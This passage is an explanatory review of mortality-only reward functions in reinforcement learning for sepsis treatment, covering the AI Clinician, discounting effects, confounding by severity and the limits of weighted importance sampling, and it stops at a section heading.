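# Mortality-only reward functions in reinforcement learning for clinical treatment

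## Sepsis treatment, and how a program learns a treatment rule from records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which action to take in each situation to collect the most reward over time. Medical researchers have used it to derive treatment rules from hospital records, especially in intensive care. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 such studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of which sought the best dose of a drug. Before learning starts, the designer must choose a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. Under a mortality-only reward, survival earns a positive number, death earns a negative one, and nothing else counts. The AI Clinician, a dosing system for sepsis that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, used this kind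 of reward, as did several other well-known systems.

### Sepsis and the two dosing decisions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. In septic shock, its most dangerous form, the circulation also fails. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the current international treatment guideline, give yearly figures of about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths. Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, cite a newer estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths in 2021, so both counts are somewhat uncertain. Many survivors go home with new or worse physical, cognitive or mental-health problems.

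Intensive-care staff measure organ dysfunction with the SOFA score, which dates from 1996. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* describes how it grades six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher score means worse function. SOFA-2, a 2025 revision, predicts death only slightly better than the original, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*. The sepsis systems of 2017 and 2018 used the original score because SOFA-2 did not yet exist.

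Antibiotics attack the infection. To keep blood flowing to the organs, the clinical team also decides every few hours how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor to give. The fluid is usually a crystalloid, a salt solution, which fills the circulation so that the heart has more to pump. A vasopressor, most often norepinephrine, narrows the blood vessels, which raises blood pressure. Too much fluid collects in the lungs and other tissues and can impair organs, while vasopressors can cut off the blood supply to tissue (ischemia), as SGEM (2026), an emergency-medicine education site, summarizes. Hamadtalla and colleagues add that in a patient who has had too little fluid, a vasopressor may raise arterial pressure while flow through the smallest vessels gets worse.

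How much fluid and vasopressor to give, and in what order, remains uncertain. Prescott and colleagues suggest at least 30 ml of crystalloid per kilogram in the first three hours, which is 2.1 litres for a 70 kg person. They rate the evidence for this as low certainty because it comes from observational studies. They rate the evidence for starting with fluid and adding a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low as very low certainty. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's official list of the same recommendations, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid after the first 30 ml per kilogram. The evidence is stronger for the initial blood-pressure target, a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg.

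Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) have since compared two ways of starting treatment in the ARISE FLUIDS trial. They randomly assigned 1,000 adults with septic shock, at 51 sites in three countries, to either little fluid with early vasopressors or more fluid with later vasopressors. Over the first 24 hours, the median patient received 1.1 litres of fluid in the vasopressor group and 2.2 litres in the fluids group. In both groups, the median patient spent 76 of the 90 days alive and out of hospital. By day 90, 16.4% of the vasopressor group and 14.4% of the fluids group had died, a difference that chance could easily produce. Fluid on the lungs was reported less often in the vasopressor group (0.6% against 5.0%), but staff knew which treatment each patient had and may have reported it unevenly.

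The trial does not settle what any one patient needs. Its estimate of the relative risk of death with early vasopressors has a wide margin of error, from 0.85 to 1.54. Even if the average difference is zero, some patients may do better on fluid and others on vasopressors. The trial's prespecified subgroups showed no such split, but Hamadtalla and colleagues found signs of one across the studies they reviewed, with the benefit of early vasopressors concentrated in patients with features such as very low diastolic pressure. Most of those studies were observational, and such comparisons are hard to trust because the sickest patients get vasopressors soonest. Trials are slow and mostly measure effects on the average patient, and Liu and colleagues put the share of intensive care treatment recommendations that rest on randomized trials at only 9%. Records are therefore appealing, since they are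 plentiful and already exist.

### One patient as a sequence of decisions

Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives in intensive care with pneumonia, low blood pressure and a SOFA score of 8. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, show how to turn a stay like hers into a reinforcement-learning problem. They divide each patient's record into four-hour steps. Her *state* at each step summarizes her condition, including her age, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the pair of fluid and vasopressor doses she gets over the next four hours. They sort fluid doses into five levels, from none to the highest quarter of what physicians had prescribed, and do the same for vasopressors, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions. She then makes a *transition* to a new state, in which her blood pressure may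 have recovered or her kidneys may have begun to fail. Transitions are probabilistic because the same dose in the same state can lead to different results.

The method makes the strong assumption that the state contains everything about the patient's past that affects what happens next. For example, two patients with identical readings are in different situations if only one has already had six litres of fluid, but the method can't distinguish them if the state leaves out the total fluid given.

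The *reward* is a number that comes with each step. In the set-up of Gottesman and colleagues it is zero at every step except the last, where it is positive if the patient survives and negative if she dies; their calculations use +100 and −100. A *policy* is a rule that names an action for every state, rather like a clinical protocol with a great many branches. To compare policies, the program needs a single figure for a whole stay. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the usual one, the discounted sum of rewards:

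G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and the sum runs to the end of the stay. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1; below 1, it makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a policy is the expected G, or its average over the patients the policy would treat. In the cohort of Gottesman and colleagues, 21% of patients died and the average stay had 13 steps. With γ at 0.95, the physicians' policy has a value of roughly 0.95¹³ × (0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 100), or 30. If nobody died and stays kept the same length, the value would be about 51.

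In a mortality-only system, discounting has the side effect of making the timing of an outcome matter. Survival after 6 steps, which is one day, adds 0.95⁶ × 100 = 74 to the sum, while survival after 20 steps adds only 36. Deaths at the same points subtract 74 and 36. The program therefore favours quick recoveries over slow ones and slow deaths over quick ones, even though its designer specified only survival. With γ below 1, a two-valued reward does express the aim of a shorter stay, although Riachi and colleagues object that it cannot express secondary aims of this kind. Whoever chose γ also set the weight of that aim, perhaps without thinking about length of stay.

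### How a reward at the end reaches the first dose

A program that gets its only reward at the end of the stay still has to learn which early doses were good ones. It does so by working backwards. Write Q(s, a) for the expected discounted sum when the patient is in state s, receives action a, and gets the best available action at every step from then on. The Bellman optimality equation ties each step to the one after it:

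Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average, over the possible next states, of the highest Q available there)

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the woman's stay have only two decisions. By the second, she is either stable or worse. If she is stable, the best dose gives her a 90% chance of survival, so the highest Q is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. If she is worse, the best dose gives her a 60% chance, and the highest Q is 20. At the first decision the reward is zero whatever the team does. But suppose that more fluid leaves such a patient stable 70% of the time, and a vasopressor 50% of the time. Then, with γ at 0.95:

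- more fluid: 0 + 0.95 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20) = 58.9
- vasopressor: 0 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20) = 47.5

The learned policy selects fluid at the first decision, even though no reward is given at that step. For a longer stay, the method repeats the same calculation from the last step back to the first. In the simplest version of the method, the percentages come from counting how often past patients in a given state became stable after a given dose, so the policy can be no better than those counts.

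### Learning offline, and what the records contain

A program that learns a board game can play millions of games and try unusual moves to see what follows. Riachi and colleagues point out that this kind of experiment is infeasible or even unethical with patients. The program must therefore learn *offline*, using only records of completed stays, in which physicians chose the doses for their own reasons.

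Most of the sepsis systems learned from MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. According to Liu and colleagues, version III covers about 43,000 critical-care patients admitted between 2001 and 2012. Version IV adds later years. Gottesman and colleagues selected 19,275 patients with sepsis from version III. For each patient they had 47 features, including demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. They also had the doses of fluid and vasopressor, and whether the patient died within 90 days of entering intensive care.

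A database of this kind follows patients while they are in hospital. It may include a date of death from an outside source, but it usually contains nothing about how survivors live afterwards, such as whether they can walk or have gone back to work. It also usually lacks structured fields for patients' wishes that a program could read directly. Those wishes are mostly recorded in doctors' and nurses' free-text notes, or reduced to a brief entry such as a do-not-resuscitate order. A designer who wants to reward anything beyond survival and bedside measurements has to find the data elsewhere.

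*Off-policy evaluation* uses the records of patients whom physicians treated under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. Relying on old records also raises the problem of *confounding*, the distortion that arises when something that influences the choice of treatment, such as how sick the patient is, also influences the outcome.

### Survival, goals of care and treatment limitation

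A reward based on survival must specify when survival is measured, and that choice changes which patients count as survivors. *Hospital mortality* counts deaths before discharge. *Ninety-day mortality* counts deaths anywhere within 90 days of a fixed starting point, such as admission to intensive care. Liu and colleagues describe a system for blood-sugar targets in sepsis that gives +100 if the patient is alive at 90 days and −100 if not, and a system for choosing medications that gives +15 or −15 according to survival to hospital discharge. The two measures can give quite different counts. In ARISE FLUIDS, 148 patients died within 90 days, 106 of them in a hospital, so a reward based on survival to discharge would have counted about 40 of the patients who died as successes. It would also count as a success any patient discharged to die in a hospice.

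*Goals of care* are what a patient wants treatment to achieve. Some patients want to live as long as possible, while others care more about getting home or being free of pain. SCCM tells clinicians to discuss these goals with patients or their families and suggests doing so within 72 hours, based on low-certainty evidence. A *treatment limitation* is a decision, by or for a patient, to forgo or stop some life-sustaining treatment, such as a ventilator. Limitations often follow from goals but are distinct from them. For example, someone who wants more time may accept every treatment for a week and agree to reconsider then if there is no improvement, which clinicians call a time-limited trial. SCCM found too little evidence to make a recommendation about such trials.

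Clinicians kept many patients with treatment limitations out of ARISE FLUIDS, as Peake and colleagues acknowledge, so the best recent evidence on dosing provides little information about them. Hospital records include these patients unless the designer removes them. If they remain, a mortality-only reward assigns the same −100 to a death that followed a decision to stop treatment as to a death that everyone was trying to prevent.

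Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, write that rewards "require clinician input" and give stable vital signs and survival at the end of the stay as examples. They also observe that each treatment decision affects the patient's quality of life after recovery. People who agree on these points can still disagree about the reward. Some would reward only survival. Others would also reward improvements in physiology during treatment, or subtract something for disability and the burden of treatment. Some critics doubt that the records can show which treatment saves lives, whatever the reward. People also disagree about whether the reward values should be chosen by the engineers who build the system, the clinicians who would use it, or the patient.

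## The case for rewarding survival alone

The simplest view is that the reward should depend only on survival. The AI Clinician made this view widely known in October 2018, when *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) reported a higher estimated value for the system's doses than for those clinicians had given. Most later sepsis systems use part of the AI Clinician's design.

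### How the AI Clinician works

The team developed the system on 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals in Philips's eRI database. Testing on other hospitals guards against a policy that fits only the habits of the Boston hospital where the MIMIC data was collected. The team excluded patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn treatment, because decisions in those cases were no longer meant to help the patient survive.

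Each patient's record contains 48 variables, including age, chronic illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values and the fluids and vasopressors received, averaged or summed over four-hour steps. In MIMIC-III the record runs from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, so it covers at most 72 hours, or 18 steps. A missing measurement takes the last recorded value for a limited time, and the remaining gaps in MIMIC-III are filled from similar patients.

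The method relies on counts of past patients in the same state, but no two patients ever have the same 48 readings. Komorowski and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to sort all the four-hour steps into 750 groups with similar readings, and treated each group as one state. Far fewer groups would have put quite different patients in the same state, while more than 1,000 would have left many states with too few patients for useful counts. Two further states, death and discharge, end the record.

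The actions are the usual 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. For each treatment, one level is zero and the other four each cover a quarter of the non-zero doses that clinicians prescribed. The top fluid level is more than 530 ml in four hours, and the top vasopressor level is more than 0.45 micrograms of norepinephrine (or the equivalent) per kilogram per minute. The recommended dose is the median dose within the selected level.

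Even with only 750 states, the 25 possible doses make 18,750 combinations of state and dose, and the training records supply only about ten steps for each on average. Many combinations have far fewer. The team therefore removed every transition seen fewer than five times, which restricts the policy to doses that clinicians gave fairly often. In a 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues report that more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where 5% or less did.

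The reward is +100 at the end of the record if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies, and zero at every earlier step. In development, survival meant being alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. The record stops after three days at most, so a death on day 60 counts as −100 at the end of day three. The team chose a discount factor of 0.99 so that late deaths would weigh nearly as much as early ones. Over 18 steps, this factor reduces a reward of 100 to 83, whereas 0.95 would reduce it to 40. Discounting therefore creates a fairly weak preference for quick recoveries and slow deaths here.

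The program then finds a policy by *policy iteration*. It starts from a random policy and uses the Bellman equation to calculate the value of every state under that policy. It then switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats both steps until no state changes its action. The final policy is the best one for the estimated transitions, but not necessarily for real patients.

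The clustering and the choice of training patients both involve chance, so the team built 500 models, each from a different random 80% of the MIMIC-III records, and scored each on the remaining 20%. They scored the models with weighted importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation that gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled the policy's. They kept the model with the highest lower confidence bound on its value, a pessimistic estimate, and tested it on the eRI data.

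### What the system recommended, and how it scored

The eRI database had no information on survival at 90 days, so the test used survival to hospital discharge instead. The team first checked in MIMIC-III that a model trained on hospital mortality also performed well. The main result therefore does not cover deaths after discharge, which made up about two in five of the 90-day deaths in the MIMIC-III cohort (18.9% of patients had died by day 90, but only 11.3% died in hospital).

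On the eRI patients, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the clinicians. Without discounting, these values would correspond to survival rates of roughly 92% and 78%. Discounting shrinks the values, so the corresponding survival rates should be somewhat higher, and 83.6% of the test patients did leave hospital alive. Taken at face value, the estimate would mean that the AI Clinician's doses prevent more than half of the deaths. Komorowski and colleagues did not claim this, but wrote that reducing mortality by even a small percentage would save several tens of thousands of lives a year worldwide. Critics dispute how far patient records can support the estimate.

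The recommendations differed from practice mainly in the use of vasopressors. Patients in the test data received a vasopressor 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have given one 30% of the time. When the two doses differed, the clinicians' dose was lower 75% of the time. Most of the additional recommendations were for low doses. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average than clinicians gave, though clinicians gave more than the recommended volume about as often as they gave less.

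The clinicians' vasopressor dose was very close to the recommended one 58% of the time, and their fluid dose 36% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses came closest to the recommendations, and it rose as the gap widened in either direction. Komorowski and colleagues later pointed out that this comparison averages the gap over a patient's whole record, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and then a litre less counts as a perfect match.

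The team also tested for one possible unfair advantage. Hospital databases list a laboratory result at the time staff took the sample, so the program could use results before the clinicians had them. When the team moved the recorded times of the slower tests four hours later, the estimated value hardly changed (85.1).

The researchers ended their 2018 paper by calling for clinical trials with real-time data in different healthcare settings. In 2019 they described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and accepted that this first model might have learned some wrong decisions. *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the announcement from Imperial College London, was bolder. In it, Wighton wrote that the system had matched or beaten the doctors' decisions 98% of the time, and reported plans to try it in British hospitals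 and commercialise it.

### Why count only survival

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues said they chose 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients". The claim is clearly strong in sepsis, since almost one in five of their MIMIC-III patients had died by day 90, and a good blood pressure reading matters little to someone who dies a week later. But they cited no study of what patients want. They were answering critics who wanted the program to give more weight to low blood pressure, and they replied that treating patients to improve short-term readings can worsen long-term survival. That supports ranking survival above blood pressure, but it doesn't show that patients care only about survival.

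A second argument is that a survival reward needs no hand-set weights. Suppose that the designer gives a for survival and b for death, where a is larger than b. If a policy leads to survival with probability p, and there is no discounting, its expected reward is

pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b)

If survival earns a reward of a and death earns a lower reward of b, the best policy is the one with the highest probability of survival, p, whatever the values of a and b. Rewards of ±1, ±15 and ±100 therefore lead to the same policy. If the reward also includes a third outcome, the designer has to decide how bad it is compared with the other two, and the best policy can depend on that choice.

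In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) trained one policy for diabetes and another for sepsis. The diabetes policy earns 1 point at each visit if the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, is at or below 7%. It loses 2 points for an episode of dangerously low blood sugar and 4 points for a complication or death. A complication such as heart failure therefore carries the same penalty as death, and four visits with HbA1c at or below 7% offset either. These relative weights need a justification that the sepsis reward, which is +1 for survival and −1 for death, does not.

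Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for their survival reward in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They write that using only the hospital outcome avoids fixing trade-offs between physiological targets in advance. This is an advantage when clinicians disagree about the targets. However, the reward still makes trade-offs that the designer doesn't have to state openly, such as giving disability a weight of zero by leaving it out.

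Discounting also weakens the argument, because with a discount factor below 1 the choice of a and b can change the policy. Take two invented treatments and a factor of 0.99. Under treatment A, 50% of patients survive, and the others die after 2 steps. Under treatment B, 48% survive, and the others die after 18 steps. Survivors recover after 10 steps in both cases. With rewards of ±100:

- treatment A: 0.50 × 90.4 − 0.50 × 98.0 = −3.8
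- treatment B: 0.48 × 90.4 − 0.52 × 83.4 = 0.0

The program would choose B, under which fewer patients survive, because B postpones the deaths. If death earned 0 instead of −100, A would be worth 45.2 and B 43.4, and the program would choose A. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses this kind of reward, with +100 for survival and 0 otherwise. It also evaluates policies without discounting, so a policy's value is the percentage of patients who survive.

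Survival to hospital discharge is also recorded much more reliably than treatment or physiology. It is a single fact that needs no interpretation, and hospitals have every reason to record it correctly. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions in the eRI database, and they had to drop 331 of its 459 intensive care units because fluid and vasopressor records were too sparse. Laboratory values are missing for long stretches, so any reward based on them relies partly on guesses. A survival reward avoids those guesses, although the missing values still affect the states. Deaths after discharge are harder to trace, so the eRI test had to leave them out.

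A survival reward is also hard to misspecify. A program rewarded for a substitute, such as blood pressure, may raise it in ways that don't help the patient, for instance by giving fluid until the pressure looks right. If the reward is survival itself, a real increase in the reward means that more patients survive. But this protection depends on how survival is defined. Nambiar and colleagues count a death only if it falls within 48 hours of the last recorded step. Sun and Tang count survival at discharge or at the end of the record, which lasts 80 hours at most. They report a survival rate of about 94% under clinicians, whereas 81% of the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III patients were alive at day 90. Under either definition, a policy that only delayed deaths from the third day to the tenth could look like a success.

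Survival is also an outcome that clinical trials already measure. The ARISE FLUIDS trial counted deaths by day 90, and the trials of blood-pressure targets that Komorowski and colleagues cite also compared mortality. A policy trained on 90-day survival can therefore be tested in a trial that measures the same outcome. Researchers who reject survival as a reward still tend to evaluate policies by it. *medR* (2026) proposes a reward made of physiological measurements, without mortality, but uses mortality to judge whether that reward leads to good policies. It objects to mortality as a reward because individual outcomes are noisy. A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very sick one may die despite the best care.

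This noise is the main technical drawback of a survival reward, and the defenders accept it. In the training data of Pei and colleagues, 4,043 patients account for 39,425 treatment steps, so the program gets one outcome for about every ten decisions and has to work out which of them mattered. The defenders see this as the kind of problem that reinforcement learning exists to solve. Komorowski and colleagues argued that the method can judge a whole series of decisions by their long-term result, which they thought human clinicians often do badly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) likewise calls a reward at the end of treatment more reasonable than short-term rewards built from prior knowledge, since the real outcomes appear only then. But it cautions that most healthcare studies that had tackled such sparse rewards covered only three or four decisions. An intensive-care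 record with 18 steps is a good deal harder. The survey also cites earlier work which found that a program that ignores short-term rewards entirely can miss important links between states and actions.

### How widely the reward spread

The AI Clinician team published its code and the database queries that produce its sepsis dataset. The team reported that well over a dozen preprints had used the dataset by March 2019. Sun and Tang list 13 sepsis studies from 2017 to 2025, including the AI Clinician. All used MIMIC-III, and 11 used four-hour steps, which Sun and Tang trace to the AI Clinician. Not all adopted its reward. One study inferred a reward from clinicians' behaviour, and another gave frequent rewards during the stay. Even so, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls a reward of +R for survivors and −R for everyone else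 "a widely used baseline", meaning that researchers often compare new rewards against it.

Some later systems kept the reward and changed the learning method. Methods that stay close to clinicians' habits rarely recommend an uncommon dose, even when it might be better, so Nambiar and colleagues showed the program more examples of uncommon doses during training. *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment* (2025) combines the reward with a technique for protecting patients' data. It justifies the reward in one line, saying that the authors focus on patient survival.

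*Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) replaced the fixed discount factor with the estimated chance that a patient in a given state survives the next step under a given treatment. The only reward is 1 for a patient who leaves alive. The value of a treatment can therefore be read as a probability of survival, and it falls at the step where a danger to the patient arises.

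Researchers have also used this reward outside sepsis. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for patients who arrive in hospital short of breath. Each day the policy chooses whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys remove fluid. They used the same reward and discount factor as the AI Clinician and cut off each patient's record after eight days.

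The most recent design is from Pei and colleagues, who trained a language model on clinicians' past doses so that it can read a patient's measurements as text and propose doses a clinician might choose. At each step the model proposes eight doses. A separate program, trained on the survival reward, estimates the value of each and picks one, favoring doses on which its own estimates agree. On 500 MIMIC-III patients held out of training, the system's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians', on a scale from −1 to +1 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Ignoring discounting, that is about 11 more survivors per 100 patients, in a group where about 15 per 100 died. Like the AI Clinician's result, this is an estimate from old records.

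| System | Task | Reward for survival / death | Who counts as a survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician (2018) | Sepsis | +100 / −100 | Alive at day 90 (development) or at hospital discharge (test) |
| *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* | Critical illness | +1 / 0 | Released alive |
| Nambiar and colleagues | Sepsis | +1 / −1 | No death within 48 hours of the last step |
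| Lee and colleagues | Shortness of breath | +100 / −100 | Discharged alive |
| *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment* | Sepsis | +15 / −15 | Alive at the end |
| Sun and Tang | Sepsis | +100 / 0 | Alive at discharge or at the end of a record of up to 80 hours |
| Pei and colleagues | Sepsis | +100 / −100, rescaled to ±1 | Alive according to the recorded hospital outcome |

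The popularity of mortality-only rewards is weak evidence that they are right. A team using a published dataset to compare its learning method with earlier ones has good reason to keep the same reward, whatever it thinks of that reward. The systems also agree less than their rewards suggest, since none of the later ones in the table follows patients to day 90, the endpoint Komorowski and colleagues chose for the patients' sake.

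## The objection that records cannot show which treatment saves lives

A program can maximize survival only if it has accurate estimates of which doses improve survival, and critics doubt that hospital records contain this information. If they are right, changing the reward would not fix the AI Clinician, because its estimates of what each dose does would still be wrong. In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues advise readers of such studies to ask whether the program had every variable that influenced the clinicians' decisions, how many patients the evaluation is effectively based on, and whether the policy will behave as intended on new patients. Komorowski, Faisal and Celi, who helped to build the AI Clinician, also helped to write these guidelines.

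### How hidden severity makes the better dose look worse

Clinicians treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients die more often whatever the treatment. This is confounding by severity, and it can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same recorded state. Half are mildly ill and half are severely ill, a difference that clinicians can see at the bedside but that is missing from the record. The clinicians give a low dose to 80% of the mild patients and a high dose to 80% of the severe ones.

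| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 patients, 40 deaths (10%) | 100 patients, 8 deaths (8%) |
| Severe | 100 patients, 50 deaths (50%) | 400 patients, 160 deaths (40%) |
| Everyone in the state | 500 patients, 90 deaths (18%) | 500 patients, 168 deaths (33.6%) |

The high dose is better for both groups, but the program has only the bottom row. With rewards of ±100 and no discounting, it estimates a value of 64 for the low dose and 32.8 for the high dose, so it picks the low dose for everyone. The predicted death rate is 18%, but the actual rate would be 30%. That is higher than the 25.8% under the clinicians and the 24% if everyone received the high dose.

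If the record showed severity, the program would treat mild and severe patients as separate states and choose correctly. The AI Clinician's 48 variables capture much of a patient's severity, but they can't capture everything clinicians act on. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a doctor's clinical intuition, which influences treatment but isn't recorded in the chart. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) says the assumption that no such hidden confounders exist can't be verified with offline data and is often false in practice.

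Information in the record can also be lost when the program groups patients into states. In their 2018 study, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a sepsis policy. They then repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. The AI Clinician used 750 clusters, so these percentages don't apply to it directly, but they show how much a recommendation can depend on an arbitrary grouping.

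Confounding by severity usually makes heavier treatment look worse than it is. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them, so this bias alone can't explain its most distinctive advice. Other hidden factors can make heavier treatment look better than it is. For example, *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that clinicians frequently stop vasopressors because a patient is moving to comfort care, which can make stopping them look deadly. Without knowing which hidden factors affected the records, nobody can tell whether a given recommendation is wrong, or in which direction.

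### How weighted importance sampling works

The AI Clinician's estimated value came from weighted importance sampling. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critical reassessment of the field, write the estimate as:

V = (ρ₁G₁ + ρ₂G₂ + … + ρₙGₙ) ÷ (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ)

Here Gᵢ is the discounted sum of rewards for patient i, and ρᵢ is that patient's weight. The weight is the product of one ratio for each step of the patient's record. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose in that state, divided by the probability that clinicians would give it.

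Suppose that the new policy recommends exactly one dose in each state, and that a patient received the recommended dose at both of two steps. If clinicians give those doses 50% and 20% of the time, the patient's weight is (1 ÷ 0.5) × (1 ÷ 0.2) = 10. A patient who received a different dose at either step has a weight of zero. Suppose also that only three patients have nonzero weights, of 10, 4 and 2, and that the second one died. With a reward of 100 for survival, −100 for death and no discounting, the estimated value of the policy is (1,000 − 400 + 200) ÷ 16 = 50. If the first patient had died as well, the estimate would have been −75.

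The weights let a patient who received an unusual dose stand in for similar patients who received something else, but they correct only for recorded differences. In the example of hidden severity, clinicians give the low dose to half of the patients in the state, so every low-dose patient gets a weight of 2. The estimated mortality for a policy of low doses is then 18%, the same wrong figure that led the program to choose the low dose. The evaluation can't detect the mistake because it relies on the same incomplete record.

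### Why so few patients carry the estimate

The number of useful patients falls quickly as records get longer. If the policy and the clinicians agree 70% of the time, independently at each step, only 0.7¹⁸, or 0.16%, of patients match the policy over 18 steps. In a database the size of the AI Clinician's test set, that is about 129 of 79,073 patients. At 50% agreement, it is fewer than one. Real agreement is not independent from step to step, since a stable patient may need no treatment for days, so the true numbers are higher. But the patients who match throughout are likely to be those who needed little treatment.

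Gottesman and colleagues measured this in 2018. Their test data held 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those patients' records averaged 3.7 steps, against 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common dose left only 167 patients with a weight above zero, and their records averaged 6 steps. The 2019 guidelines call the number of patients who contribute to the estimate the *effective sample size*. They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

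Komorowski's team softened their policy for the evaluation so that no patient would be excluded from the estimate. The softened policy gives the recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. If that 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other doses, a single deviation still cuts a patient's weight in the estimate by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal. In practice, the estimate depends mainly on patients whose doses almost always matched the policy's recommendations.

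A mortality-only reward makes the shortage worse. Because the only reward comes at the end, a patient's record provides no information unless the whole sequence of doses matches. With a reward for blood-sugar control at every step, even a partial match would provide some information.

The AI Clinician's other supporting evidence was that patients died least often when their doses were closest to its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended for their own learned policy, and found the same U-shaped pattern. They also found it for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Most of the recommended doses are so small on the scale of the plot that the difference is nearly the same as the dose given, so the plot mostly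 shows that patients on high doses die more often, which is confounding by severity again. The AI Clinician's curve is consistent with good advice, but a useless policy could produce a similar one.

### What a score of 84.5 implies

Converting the AI Clinician's score of 84.5 to a mortality rate gives another check on it. Without discounting, the score corresponds to about 8% mortality, about half the 16.4% in the test data. This calculation uses the published figures but does not come from the paper by Komorowski and colleagues.

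Discounting lowers the mortality implied by a score. The reward comes at the last step, and the paper's evaluation formula applies the factor of 0.99 from the second step onwards, so a full-length record of 18 steps has a value of 0.99¹⁷ × 100 = 84.3 if the patient is certain to survive. The AI Clinician's score is slightly higher than that, so for full-length records it implies no deaths.

Shorter records lose less to discounting and leave more room:

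| Average record among the patients who carry the weight | Value of certain survival | Mortality implied by 84.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 steps (the maximum) | 84.3 | None |
| 14.4 steps (the MIMIC-III average) | 87.4 | 1.6% |
| 3.7 steps (as in the 2018 study by Gottesman and colleagues) | 97.3 | 6.6% |

Most records in the test data were probably long, judging by the clinicians' score. With 16.4% mortality and 18 steps per record, that score should be about 56.6, and the published estimate was 56.9. If the patients who accounted for most of the AI Clinician's score had records of typical length, almost none of them died. If their records were unusually short, a few per cent may have died, but those patients would not be typical. A quarter of the repeated estimates were above 87.7, which is higher than the score would be if every patient survived and had a 15-step record.

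It is much more likely that the weight fell on patients who were going to survive anyway than that the recommended doses would prevent nearly all deaths. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had all failed. Gottesman and colleagues applied a similar check to their own data in 2018. One method, which relied on a model of how patients respond to treatment, gave the learned policy an estimated value of about 70, although zero mortality was worth only about 50 at the average length of stay. They took this as a sign of optimistic bias.

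### The dispute over the zero-drug policy

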